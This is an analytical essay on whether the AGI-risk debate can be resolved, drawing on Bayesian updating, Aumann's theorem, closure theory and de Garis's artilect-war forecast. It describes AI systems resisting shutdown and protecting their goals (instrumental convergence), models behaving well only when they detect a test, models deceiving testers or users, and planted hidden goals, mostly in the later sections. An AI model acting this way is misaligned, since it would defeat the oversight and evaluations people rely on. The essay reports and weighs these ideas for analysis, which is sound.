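# Can the Debate over AGI Risk Be Settled, and Why Does It Keep Growing?

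## The debate, and what would count as ending it

The debate over AGI risk is about whether machines more capable than people would endanger humanity and, if so, what people should do beforehand. Mathematicians and computer scientists started it in the mid-twentieth century and for decades made up most of its participants. By late 2026 it had reached elections, parliaments and opinion polls.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, sets the threshold at the level of a human expert on basically any cognitive task, excluding tasks that need physical action. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a system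 perform well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do. A machine could meet the looser standard years before the stricter one, so two people who both forecast AGI by 2030 may be predicting different things. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to limit the term to extinction, since the debate about AI is mostly about that, and they complain that both camps use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The number means little unless the person also specifies the outcome and the time span. A 10% chance of extinction by 2050 is far more alarming than a 10% chance of loss of control at any time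 in the future, but both would appear in a headline as a P(doom) of 10%.

### The two cases

People who think the existential risk from AI is substantial usually argue in steps, which Swoboda and colleagues set out. First, designers cannot say exactly what they want a machine to do, so it may follow their instructions in a way they didn't intend, much as King Midas got the golden touch he wished for and could no longer eat. Second, a capable system has reason to keep running, gather resources and protect its goal from change, because these help with almost any goal, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. Third, a system good at AI research could improve itself repeatedly and quickly pass human ability. Bengio adds that a single trained model with the skills of a top AI researcher could run as hundreds of thousands of copies at once. By the time people discover the problem and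 try to correct the machine or switch it off, it has reason to resist and is able to succeed. Misuse is a separate route to disaster that doesn't require superintelligence, since AI might give a small group the expert knowledge to make a lethal pathogen.

The sceptics, who think the existential risk is negligible or badly argued, have more varied reasons. Some hold that present systems only predict the next word, and that general intelligence is either impossible by this method or many decades off. Others accept that AGI is possible but doubt that it would lead to superintelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that the danger was "very unlikely and speculative", and that she did not believe a superintelligent system would disregard human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Some expect people to notice trouble and step in long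 before a catastrophe, or point out that companies want to sell machines that behave as intended. Another group objects to the focus on extinction. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, argued that it draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Critics in this group cite misinformation, bias and the loss of privacy, and some add that talk of extinction benefits the companies that build AI.

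Swoboda and colleagues examined that last objection premise by premise. Its defenders say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer those discussions towards the future, and draws legislators' attention there too. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise, and thought the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Even a sound version of the objection would leave open whether AI could kill everyone, because the objection is about what people should discuss.

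They also noticed that the literature is lopsided. People concerned about AGI risk have made their case in books and journal articles, while sceptics have made theirs mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. Readers therefore often meet sceptical arguments in a loose form or in an opponent's restatement. Bengio's essay is one such restatement. Its tone is fair, but he collected the objections in order to answer them.

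In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that machines that learn could act too fast for their makers to correct them. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 for giving up some lines of research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced that he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. That month the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Academics,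 politicians and the heads of AI companies signed it. The argument has since spread into ordinary politics. This list cannot show that the debate grew steadily, because later writers picked the landmarks and thirty-five years separate Good from Joy.

### Fact, value and policy

People who argue about AGI risk are often arguing about different questions. What AI will do is a question of fact, though it is hard to answer because it concerns the future. How much risk is acceptable is a question of value. What governments and companies should do is a question of policy, and the answers to the other two inform it but don't determine it.

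Suppose everyone agreed that AI had a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century. With about eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, not counting the future generations who would never live. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might still consider that an acceptable risk. Someone else might say that no company has the right to take that risk for other people. Bengio thinks that quickly doubling life expectancy would not be worth a risk of everyone dying or losing their freedom. No measurement of an AI system would settle this disagreement. Even two people who think 1% is far too high could disagree about the remedy, if one wants a ban and the other expects a ban to give a rival country the lead.

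People can also settle the policy question before the factual one. Bengio remarks that if the world could coordinate perfectly, nobody would strictly need to work out how to control a superintelligence, because everyone could agree not to run the experiments that might create one. Humanity would then have decided what to do without finding out what would have happened otherwise.

The philosophers Engelhardt and Caplan built *Scientific controversies* (1987), the standard collection on how such disputes end, around this mixture of questions. Its *Preface* (1987) gives the safety of nuclear power and the tolerable level of benzene in a workplace as examples of seemingly scientific disputes that ethical and political interests shape throughout. In *Controversies* (2012), the social scientist Brian Martin says that separating the scientific controversy from the social one is too simple, because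 each keeps influencing the other. He studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water, which involves benefits, risks, ethics and how authorities decide. In principle a person could favor fluoridation on some of these points and oppose it on others, but the leading partisans are either for it on all four or against it on all four.

If the AGI dispute works the same way, people's answers to the three questions are linked even though the questions are distinct, so a person's opinion of a licensing law would predict their opinion of what AI can do. Separating the questions is still useful, because otherwise "the debate is over" could mean that scientists agree or only that a parliament has voted.

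### How controversies close

A controversy reaches closure when the parties or the public stop treating the question as open, however that happens. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, the opening chapter of a 1987 collection, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp complains that the everyday word doesn't distinguish disputes that end because somebody found the answer from disputes that end without one. He always treats closure as an outcome, so one then has to ask which process led to it. Five kinds of closure are useful for AI: closure by sound argument, consensus, procedure, negotiation and loss of interest.

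Sound argument ends a dispute when one side has the better reasons and the other comes to accept them. In the AGI debate, the closest equivalent would be a method for controlling systems smarter than their makers, backed by a proof or by years of hostile testing, in which even people worried about the risk could find no fault. Bengio asks for roughly this. Sceptics could also win by showing convincingly that machines cannot reach a dangerous level of ability. But Bengio puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about, and many sceptics would put it on those who predict an unprecedented catastrophe. Until the two sides agree on who has to prove what, an argument that satisfies one side may not even count as an argument to the other.

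Consensus could end the debate without proof, if nearly everyone whose opinion carries weight came to hold the same view, rightly or wrongly. Researchers, companies and governments might, for example, all treat loss of control as an ordinary engineering hazard, like metal fatigue, that calls for standards and inspectors. Bengio reports a consensus of a sort from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, in favour of investing in safety and regulation to reap the benefits of AI, but this was agreement among governments on a general aim. Experts clearly still disagreed, since Mitchell dismissed the danger in an interview five months later.

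A procedure, such as a legislative vote or a court ruling, settles what will be done without ending the disagreement. People comply because they accept the procedure. For AGI risk, an example would be a law that forbids training an AI system above a certain capability without a licence. Companies would challenge it in court, lose, and apply for licences, but engineers who thought the law foolish would still think so.

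In a negotiated closure, the parties agree to terms that neither believes are correct. People worried about AGI risk might stop demanding a halt in return for outside inspectors and slower releases, with the United States and China signing the same text. Such an agreement lasts only as long as it suits the parties. A sudden advance in AI would change what each could gain by leaving the agreement, so a deal over a changing technology is more fragile than one over, say, the site of an airport.

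A debate can also end because people lose interest. Martin recalls that the argument over nuclear winter, the effect of a nuclear war on the climate, became prominent in the 1980s and then faded into obscurity. The debate over AGI risk could fade in the same way, with the question unanswered, if progress stalled for fifteen years and investors and reporters found other subjects. But silence is a poor sign that a debate is over. The dispute over water fluoridation, for example, has flared up periodically since the 1950s, usually in places where a local decision is due.

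In the next chapter of the collection, the philosopher of science Ernan McMullin used three broader categories. He called an ending resolution when the merits of the case decide the matter, closure (in a narrower sense than Beauchamp's) when outside pressure does, and abandonment when the participants drift away. His scheme makes it easier to see that most of the endings above would not show who had been right. It also suggests that the way a debate can end depends on the question. Argument and evidence might one day settle what AI does, but a vote in parliament can settle only what a country does about it.

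Closure in one place also does not carry over to another. Another chapter, *How history and politics affect closure in biomedical discussions*, looks at the Soviet Union and suggests that no single method of closure is likely to work equally well in different countries and periods. In the early 1970s, leading American biologists feared above all that genetic engineering might accidentally produce a dangerous organism that would escape from the laboratory. Their Soviet colleagues had different main concerns about the same research. The AGI debate might likewise end in one country because a law is passed and in another because people stop paying attention to it.

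### What it would mean for the debate to intensify

Saying that a controversy is growing is as vague as saying that it has ended. "Growing" can refer to at least six things, and each can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | What one can count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, internet searches and books about AI risk | Coverage of AI as a whole grows too, so the share matters more than the total |
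| Participants | How many people take part, and from which walks of life | A few famous newcomers can look like a crowd |
| Salience | How much the issue matters to people compared with others, such as prices or health care | People may say they are worried when a pollster asks and otherwise give it no thought |
| Polarisation | How far groups' opinions move away from each other | A rise in everyone's concern leaves the distance between groups unchanged |
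| Hostility | Insults, threats, attacks on companies or their staff | More participants bring more abuse even if the average person stays as civil as before |
| Political action | Bills, votes, party programmes, campaign money | A law can come from agreement as well as from conflict |

These can move in different directions. If all parties backed the same safety law, political action would rise while polarisation fell. An accident might fill the news for a month without changing opinions. If many moderate people joined the debate, the number of participants could double and the average tone would improve.

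The most vocal people are also a poor sample of public opinion. In Martin's account of how leaders emerge in controversies, campaigners promote people who defend all of their side's positions, opponents treat any concession as weakness, and journalists prefer someone with a recognisable position on one of the two standard sides. Newspaper quotations would therefore show a lot of polarisation, whatever the public thought.

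It is also hard to show that better AI causes a fiercer debate. AI improves every year, so its progress will correlate with anything else that rises every year. Money, users and lobbying have all grown alongside scores on AI tests, but growing together does not show that one causes another. Lulls in the debate are more informative. If attention or hostility fell while AI took a large step forward, that would count against the simple theory that better AI means a fiercer debate.

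### De Garis's prediction

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who later directed an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, proposed an early, extreme version of that theory. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) expected that within a human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them. He thought the politics of the twenty-first century would then probably center on who or what was to be the dominant species on the planet, and he called for a world conference on the subject.

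De Garis developed the idea in a 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*. He estimated how far an "artilect", or artificial intellect, could exceed the brain's processing speed. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 10<sup>4</sup> connections that signal at up to 10 bits per second, which gives 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second. A handheld device that stored one bit on each atom and switched in a femtosecond would reach 10<sup>40</sup>, a trillion trillion times more. He expected storage of that density by about 2020, but this did not happen. Speed is also not the same as intelligence, as de Garis himself said of the supercomputers of 2008. But the political half of the forecast depends only on people watching machines catch up with them, not on the hardware.

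De Garis expected humanity to split into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to prevent it, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. The Terrans' main argument is the same as that of the concerned: superior machines might come to regard humans as pests and wipe them out. Unlike the sceptics, the Cosmists accept that the machines may be lethal, but they want to build them anyway as the next step in evolution. De Garis was therefore predicting a dispute over values, whereas much of the present debate is still about the facts. He expected the dispute to break out after the question of fact had largely been settled, because everyone would be able to see how clever the machines were.

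Once the science has advanced far enough, the quarrel develops in this order:

1. Household robots and similar products become smarter every year, people begin to ask whether the machines will overtake them, and the debate spreads from technical specialists to the general public.
2. As the gap in intelligence narrows, political parties form along Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg lines.
3. The exchanges between them become less polite and more heated.
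4. Alarm turns into panic. Opponents assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn or sabotage robot factories.
5. The Terrans seize power and strike first, the Cosmists are ready for them, and the war kills billions of people late in the century.

The last step depends on timing. Terrans who wait too long will face artilects that no human force can defeat, so they have reason to act early, and Cosmists who understand this have reason to arm. The predicted death toll is an extrapolation from the Napoleonic wars (1 million dead), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). Three wars are weak evidence of a trend, and at best they suggest how deadly a great war would be, not how likely this quarrel is to cause one.

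The sequence also assumes that nothing settles the dispute along the way. De Garis's reason was that by the time the public was alarmed, the industry would be the largest in the world, and neither the American nor the Chinese military could risk letting the other get ahead. Those pressures would make a law or treaty hard to achieve, but the paper does not show that they would make one impossible. The only peaceful way out it discusses is for everybody to become a Cyborg, and de Garis expected the Terrans to treat Cyborgs as another enemy.

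De Garis's only data on opinion come from his own lectures. He usually ended a talk by asking the audience whether humanity should build these "godlike massively intelligent machines" despite the risk that they might decide to wipe out humanity. Audiences usually split about evenly, or 60 to 40 one way or the other. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be.

The votes cannot support that conclusion. People who attend a lecture on artilects are not representative of any country's population, and they voted just after hearing the lecturer's case. He gives no dates, places or audience sizes. The question puts "godlike" machines and extinction in one sentence and allows only yes or no. He also observed that most people, himself included, felt strongly pulled both ways, so an audience could split evenly without containing two hostile camps. The vote also didn't measure how much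 people cared. To find out whether feeling was hardening as machines improved, he would have had to put the same question to comparable audiences over many years and report the counts.

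## Why new evidence can leave the two sides apart

According to probability theory, two people can watch the same events, reason without mistakes, and end up as far apart as they began, or further. This is a reason to doubt de Garis's assumption that the factual part of the argument would largely be over once everyone could see how clever the machines were.

### One event, two readings

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

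new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

A concerned person might put the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century at 40%, which is odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A sceptic might put it at 2%, which is odds of 0.02/0.98, or about 0.02. A company then releases a more capable model, and no disaster follows.

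Suppose both think such a quiet release was certain if AI is safe and 90% likely if it isn't. Both then multiply their odds that AI is unsafe by 0.9, which lowers the concerned person's probability to 37.5% and the sceptic's to 1.8%. The concerned person's odds remain about 33 times the sceptic's. On a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), both move down by the same distance, so the gap between them stays the same.

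| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap in points | Ratio of their odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 2% | 38 | 33 |
| One release, both use 0.9 | 37.5% | 1.8% | 36 | 33 |
| 25 releases, both use 0.9 | 4.6% | 0.15% | 4 | 33 |
| One release, 1.5 against 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 49 | 98 |

The concerned person's estimate falls below 5% only after 25 such releases. By then the two estimates are only about four percentage points apart, but the concerned person still puts the chance at about 1 in 22, and the other person puts it at about 1 in 700. Whether they agree depends on what they need the number for. They would probably sell life insurance on the same terms, but they might vote differently on a ban.

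In the table's last row, the two people read the release differently. The concerned person thinks machines have gained power while control remains unsolved, and uses a ratio of 1.5. The sceptic sees another false alarm and uses 0.5, so the release pushes them further apart.

People do read releases in these opposite ways. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Clark wrote about Claude Sonnet 4.5 a month after its launch by Anthropic, the company he co-founded. He called it excellent at coding and at long tasks, but he was alarmed that its published test results showed a jump in signs of situational awareness. It sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool. In the 2026 essay *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges took comfort from the same generation of systems because they need too much computing power and electricity for one to secretly improve itself in a basement,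 as people had early on feared, and because they understand what people mean far better than any computer could ten years earlier.

Part of the disagreement may arise because the two sides are answering different questions. The formula applies only if both people are judging the same hypothesis, which is uncertain given the loose vocabulary that Swoboda and colleagues complain of. A year without incident, for example, may be good evidence against one kind of disaster but almost none against another.

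### When rational people have to agree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have equal estimates if they have the same priors and their estimates are common knowledge. They have the same priors if they would assign the same probabilities given the same information. Their estimates are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

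His example is a coin of unknown bias, with every possible chance of heads equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had made several tosses and didn't know how many the other had made, one exchange might not be enough. They would then have to keep swapping revised estimates, but the theorem implies that they would end up agreeing.

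Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann has a small example that works like this card game. Someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the players estimate the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Alice says 1/2, and Bob, with three cards still possible, says 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's estimate in advance, yet the estimates differ. Once Bob has announced 1/3, Alice knows that the card isn't the 4. If she had learned that the card was high, she would now say 0. She repeats 1/2 instead, so Bob can rule out the 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

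Well-known people on both sides of the AGI debate have published their estimates and have not converged. One possible reason is that their priors differ, in which case Aumann's theorem doesn't apply. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that rational people who have always received the same information have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his result might count against this, because people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily". He also suggested that people may disagree because each believes the other makes systematic errors, for example by ignoring unpleasant information. A sceptic may think that the concerned spend too much time with people who share their fears, and a concerned person may think that the sceptic's salary depends on building AI, so each can hear the other's estimate without changing their own.

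The theorem is therefore more useful for diagnosing disagreements than for predicting whether people will agree. If two informed people still differ after exchanging estimates at length, they either started from different priors or distrust each other's reasoning. Researchers can investigate which, as the organisers of a later forecasting tournament tried to do.

### Doubt about what the evidence means

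The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the truth a probability above zero will eventually find it if the observations are informative. Two people with different starting beliefs should therefore agree after watching the same events for long enough. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that a small change in the assumptions can prevent this agreement.

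In the simplest model, the world is in state A or state B, and everyone sees the same endless series of signals, each marked *a* or *b*. If both people know that *a* makes up 70% of the signals in state A and 30% in state B, they will both learn the state. They can fail to agree if they are even slightly unsure of those percentages. Suppose the first person is almost sure that the share of *a* will be very close to 70% in state A or 30% in state B, while the second is almost sure that it will be very close to 72% or 28%. Each also allows a tiny chance that the signals are worthless. The share settles at 70%, and the first person concludes that the state is A. The second expected 72% from a working signal, so decides that the signals are worthless and returns to the original estimate of how likely A is. Further signals only confirm the 70%, so the disagreement remains. Before seeing any signals,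 each person was nearly certain that they would learn the true state and that the other would not.

If the two start at 1/3 and 2/3, a gap of at least a third always remains. If they start at 40% and 2%, the final gap can vary much more. Suppose the sceptic dismisses the signals and stays at 2%. The gap grows to 98 percentage points if the concerned person becomes certain of catastrophe, but shrinks to two if that person becomes certain that AI is safe. The theorem still guarantees some disagreement with these starting points, but it may be too small to matter.

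Acemoglu and colleagues use nuclear inspections to show why doubt about signals is reasonable. Radioactive residue at three sites in a country looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue at every site suggests a faulty instrument. People react to AI safety tests in the same way. They worry about a model if it alone deceives its testers, but some people will start to suspect the test if every model does.

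They also proved that two people's beliefs can come close together for a long time and then separate, as they move from coarse to finer information. So even if the concerned and the sceptics drew closer for a few years, they might not stay close.

The result depends on how people's doubts are distributed. Agreement is fragile if they think large surprises are fairly plausible, but it holds up if they think such surprises are extremely rare. The model also assumes that people watch one kind of signal forever and that the world doesn't change. In the debate over AI, people can invent new tests, and engineers can make the systems safer or more dangerous. So even if more of the same evidence never brings the two sides together, a new kind of evidence still could.

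A single event can also make two rational people more certain of opposite conclusions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, give the example of a half-finished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice believes Smith has white and Bob believes Jones does, so it is rational for Alice to decide that Smith is the better player and for Bob to decide that Jones is.

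The two can diverge like this only if they also disagree about something else that changes what the evidence means. If they disagree only about the hypothesis, here who plays better, the evidence must favour the same side for both. Such a further disagreement might explain a 1991 study by the psychologist Scott Plous, who gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same account of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. Supporters became more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents more certain that it is unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged plants by how well they contain them, while opponents may have treated any breakdown as a sign of danger.

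For AI, the further factor might be whether dangerous systems give early notice. Consider the event that a stronger model arrives, control is still unsolved, and no disaster follows. Suppose both sides accept these figures:

- If AI is heading for catastrophe and trouble comes suddenly, the event has an 80% chance.
- If AI is heading for catastrophe and trouble shows itself early, it has a 20% chance, because something would probably have gone visibly wrong.
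- If AI is safe, it has a 50% chance, because progress might have stalled or someone might have solved control.

Someone who is 92% sure that trouble would come suddenly gets a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, while someone who is 92% sure that it would appear early gets about 0.5 (the table's last row). The two disagree only about early notice and their starting estimates, so early notice would be a crux. Arguing about each new release would drive them apart, but research on whether dangerous behaviour appears first in weaker systems could bring them together.

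Jern and colleagues show that the results of these studies don't prove the people in them were irrational, but they don't claim that those people were rational. When they ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities in the kinds of structure that allow divergence, between 5% and 12% of the trials produced it. Rational divergence therefore isn't extremely rare, but it isn't necessarily the explanation when the two sides move apart.

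In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out a stricter limit. Under standard Bayesian assumptions, your present estimate must equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold later. The concerned person in the example gives the quiet release a 60% chance, and it would raise their estimate from 40% to 50%. The other outcomes must then lower it to 25% on average, since 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40. A concerned person who knows in advance that every release will be alarming should have raised their estimate already, and a sceptic who plans to call every release a false alarm should have lowered theirs.

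If the pair read five releases in a row with likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, their probabilities would move to 84% and 0.06%. If either could predict those shifts, standard Bayesian reasoning could not be producing them. Dorst observes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's beliefs often do move in predictable directions, but thinks this can still be rational under a different theory of evidence. Either way, both camps can test themselves by asking what a release would have to look like to move them the other way.

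### Extinction and the quiet years

Some obstacles to settling the debate are specific to AGI risk. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to admit having been wrong or to collect on a bet. Sceptics can't win outright either, because however many years pass safely, the disaster might still come later. These obstacles apply in full only to extinction, since people who had permanently lost control of their future might be alive to say so. Dated forecasts also help, because someone who gives a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2035 will have to explain the result in 2036.

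The years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence against AGI risk than they seem. Most concerned people expect disaster from systems more capable than humans, so, like the sceptics, they expected no catastrophe before such systems existed. The likelihood ratio for each release without a catastrophe is therefore close to 1. With a ratio of 0.9, the concerned person needed 25 such releases to fall below 5%, but with a ratio of 0.99 they would need 253.

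This obstacle is temporary. Someone might think that if superintelligence is going to destroy humanity, there is a 90% chance it does so within five years of its arrival. If those five years pass without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and a 40% estimate of the risk falls to about 6%. The absence of catastrophe, which is almost no evidence before superintelligence arrives, would be strong evidence afterward, though people would first have to agree that a superintelligence existed.

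### The missing fire alarm

Such agreement may come late. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that nothing short of a working AGI will convince everyone that AGI is near. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is among the most pessimistic of those concerned about AGI risk.

He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Everyone tried to look calm while checking the others, who also looked calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people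 leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge, in Aumann's sense. Each person knows that the others have heard it and that nobody will look foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect only ambiguous signs that AGI is near. Experts close to a breakthrough often don't see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Every milestone is also ambiguous. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed progress in AI, but it also showed that chess was easier to automate than people had thought. Finally, few experts seemed to have a definite forecast. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name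 the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

He expected the argument to continue into the last years before AGI. Doubters would still be pointing out, he wrote, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI systems have since done both, and doubters have moved to other shortcomings, which fits his forecast. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explanatory web page, lists milestones that people once proposed as signs that AGI was near, including chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI passed them all without any general agreement that AGI was about to arrive. (The page keeps fire alarms separate from warning shots, which are incidents that show danger.)

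Still, the argument doesn't support "never." The flight and fission stories are two striking surprises, picked from a history that also contains technologies people saw coming for years. The smoke experiment is about embarrassment, which can fade without new evidence, because every famous scientist who expresses worry in public makes it easier for the next one. A government or scientific body could also create a fire alarm by announcing in advance which test results would trigger which measures. The public might accept the trigger even while experts disputed what the results meant. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had made a convincing proposal of this kind, but that doesn't make one impossible.

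### Can anyone refute the case for doom?

Critics suspect that the missing alarm is convenient for people who predict disaster. If no event before AGI would clearly confirm the danger, perhaps none would clearly count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They write that one would expect a book with such a title to be full of evidence, but that this one is not. They are not neutral either, since they run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

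The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes a different complaint in an essay about "undefeatable" arguments for doom. In Gyges's summary, people believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because of any particular argument, and having many arguments is no merit in itself. Refuting one of them would then change little. Gyges goes further and finds "no specific falsifiability criteria" for the belief. Gyges thinks two developments should have weakened it: powerful AI needs huge data centres, and language models turned out to grasp human values fairly easily. Because the believers did not change their position, Gyges concludes that they do not base it on evidence.

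This last inference is hasty, because believers may have thought that neither development bore much on their main reason for worry. Their usual answer about values is that they never doubted that a clever machine could understand what people want, only that it would care. That answer may be right, but it would be more convincing if they had written down in advance what they expected language models to be like.

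Defenders also reply that evidence can decide between two theories only where their predictions differ. The concerned disagreed with people who expected AI to remain a narrow, passive tool, and general systems that carry out long tasks independently are evidence for the concerned side. Other sceptics expected the same kind of AI as the concerned did but thought it would turn out well. These two views predict the same things until the final outcome, so nothing observed before then can decide between them. Critics answer that a theory compatible with everything that could happen is empty, whatever its rival predicts.

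The two sides can make progress by looking for events to which they assign different probabilities. Suppose the concerned side gives an 80% chance that by 2030 AI systems in ordinary use will have tried, without prompting, to prevent people from shutting them down, and sceptics give 20%. If this happens, an onlooker should multiply the odds that the concerned side's general view is right by 4. If it doesn't, the onlooker should divide them by 4. Several such forecasts could change opinion a lot without any catastrophe. The concerned side has not always offered them. In a LessWrong discussion of *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a defender of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* admitted that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

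Sceptics could also be asked what evidence would worry them. Gyges would worry about evidence against any of the essay's technical arguments, and considers the one about energy the weakest. If new algorithms or computers were far more efficient, small groups might be able to build dangerous systems quickly. Someone can check that forecast. The charge that nobody can refute the case for doom is partly a complaint about the habits of its proponents, which they can change.

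### Questions that experiments cannot reach

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used the term "trans-scientific" in his 1972 article *Science and Trans-Science* for questions that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether very low doses of radiation cause mutations. Any effect would be so small that a reliable experiment might need eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a very rare reactor accident, which engineers could measure directly only by building a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years.

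P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, is more trans-scientific than either, since it can't be measured directly with only one Earth to observe. Yudkowsky similarly says we would need a thousand Earths to find out whether victory at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

But engineers do estimate the risk of reactor accidents, by testing pumps and valves and working out how failures could combine. Some parts of the AI question can also be tested, such as whether training can give a system a hidden goal or whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. Any overall estimate will still depend on judgements about which parts have been left out, and people will dispute those judgements. Weinberg thought trans-scientific questions could eventually be closed. He wanted public, adversarial procedures to deal with them, which amounts to closure by procedure.

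A related problem is that people can disagree about whether a test works. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress, after studying a dispute about gravitational waves. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them, but other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Physicists couldn't tell who had a good detector without knowing whether there were waves to detect, and they needed a good detector to find that out.

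Tests for hidden dangers in AI can run into the same circular problem. If a model passes, it may be safe, or the test may be poor. Situational awareness, which Clark worries about, makes the problem worse, because a model that can detect a test might behave well only during tests. When a model fails, a sceptic can also blame the test, and say that the testers built an artificial situation that invited bad behaviour.

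The dispute about gravitational waves did end, however. By the later 1970s nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's results, and in 2015 far more sensitive detectors picked up a signal that physicists accepted. One way to break the circle is to calibrate the instrument on something known. Physicists put artificial pulses into the gravitational-wave detectors of Weber's time to see which ones responded. AI researchers can plant a hidden goal in a model and check whether a separate team finds it. Collins warned that calibration assumes the artificial signal resembles the real one. A planted goal may well be easier to find than one that arises by itself, but such tests can still reduce doubt. Without a success as public as the 2015 detection, the regress is more likely to prolong the argument about AI than to make it permanent.

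### When more research feeds the dispute

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that even good research can prolong a dispute. Nature is complicated, and different disciplines study different parts of it. When people want different things, each side can find sound results that support its position, and further research gives both sides more of them. In disputes over genetically modified crops, for example, ecologists tend to look at how genes spread and disturb their surroundings, while plant geneticists look at what a gene does in the crop, and both groups can be right. Sarewitz thought climate change followed the same pattern, and that politicians should bring conflicts of value into the open first instead of waiting for science to resolve them.

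AI research already offers this kind of choice. People who favour a pause can cite tests in which models deceive their users, while people who oppose one can cite medical discoveries or how well the models follow instructions. All of this evidence can be accurate, and more spending on research would produce more of it for both sides.

More research would not settle how much risk is acceptable either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as quoted by Gyges, Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds AGI, since everyone alive today will otherwise die within a few decades. That argument will appeal much more to someone who cares mainly about people now living than to someone who cares mainly about future generations.

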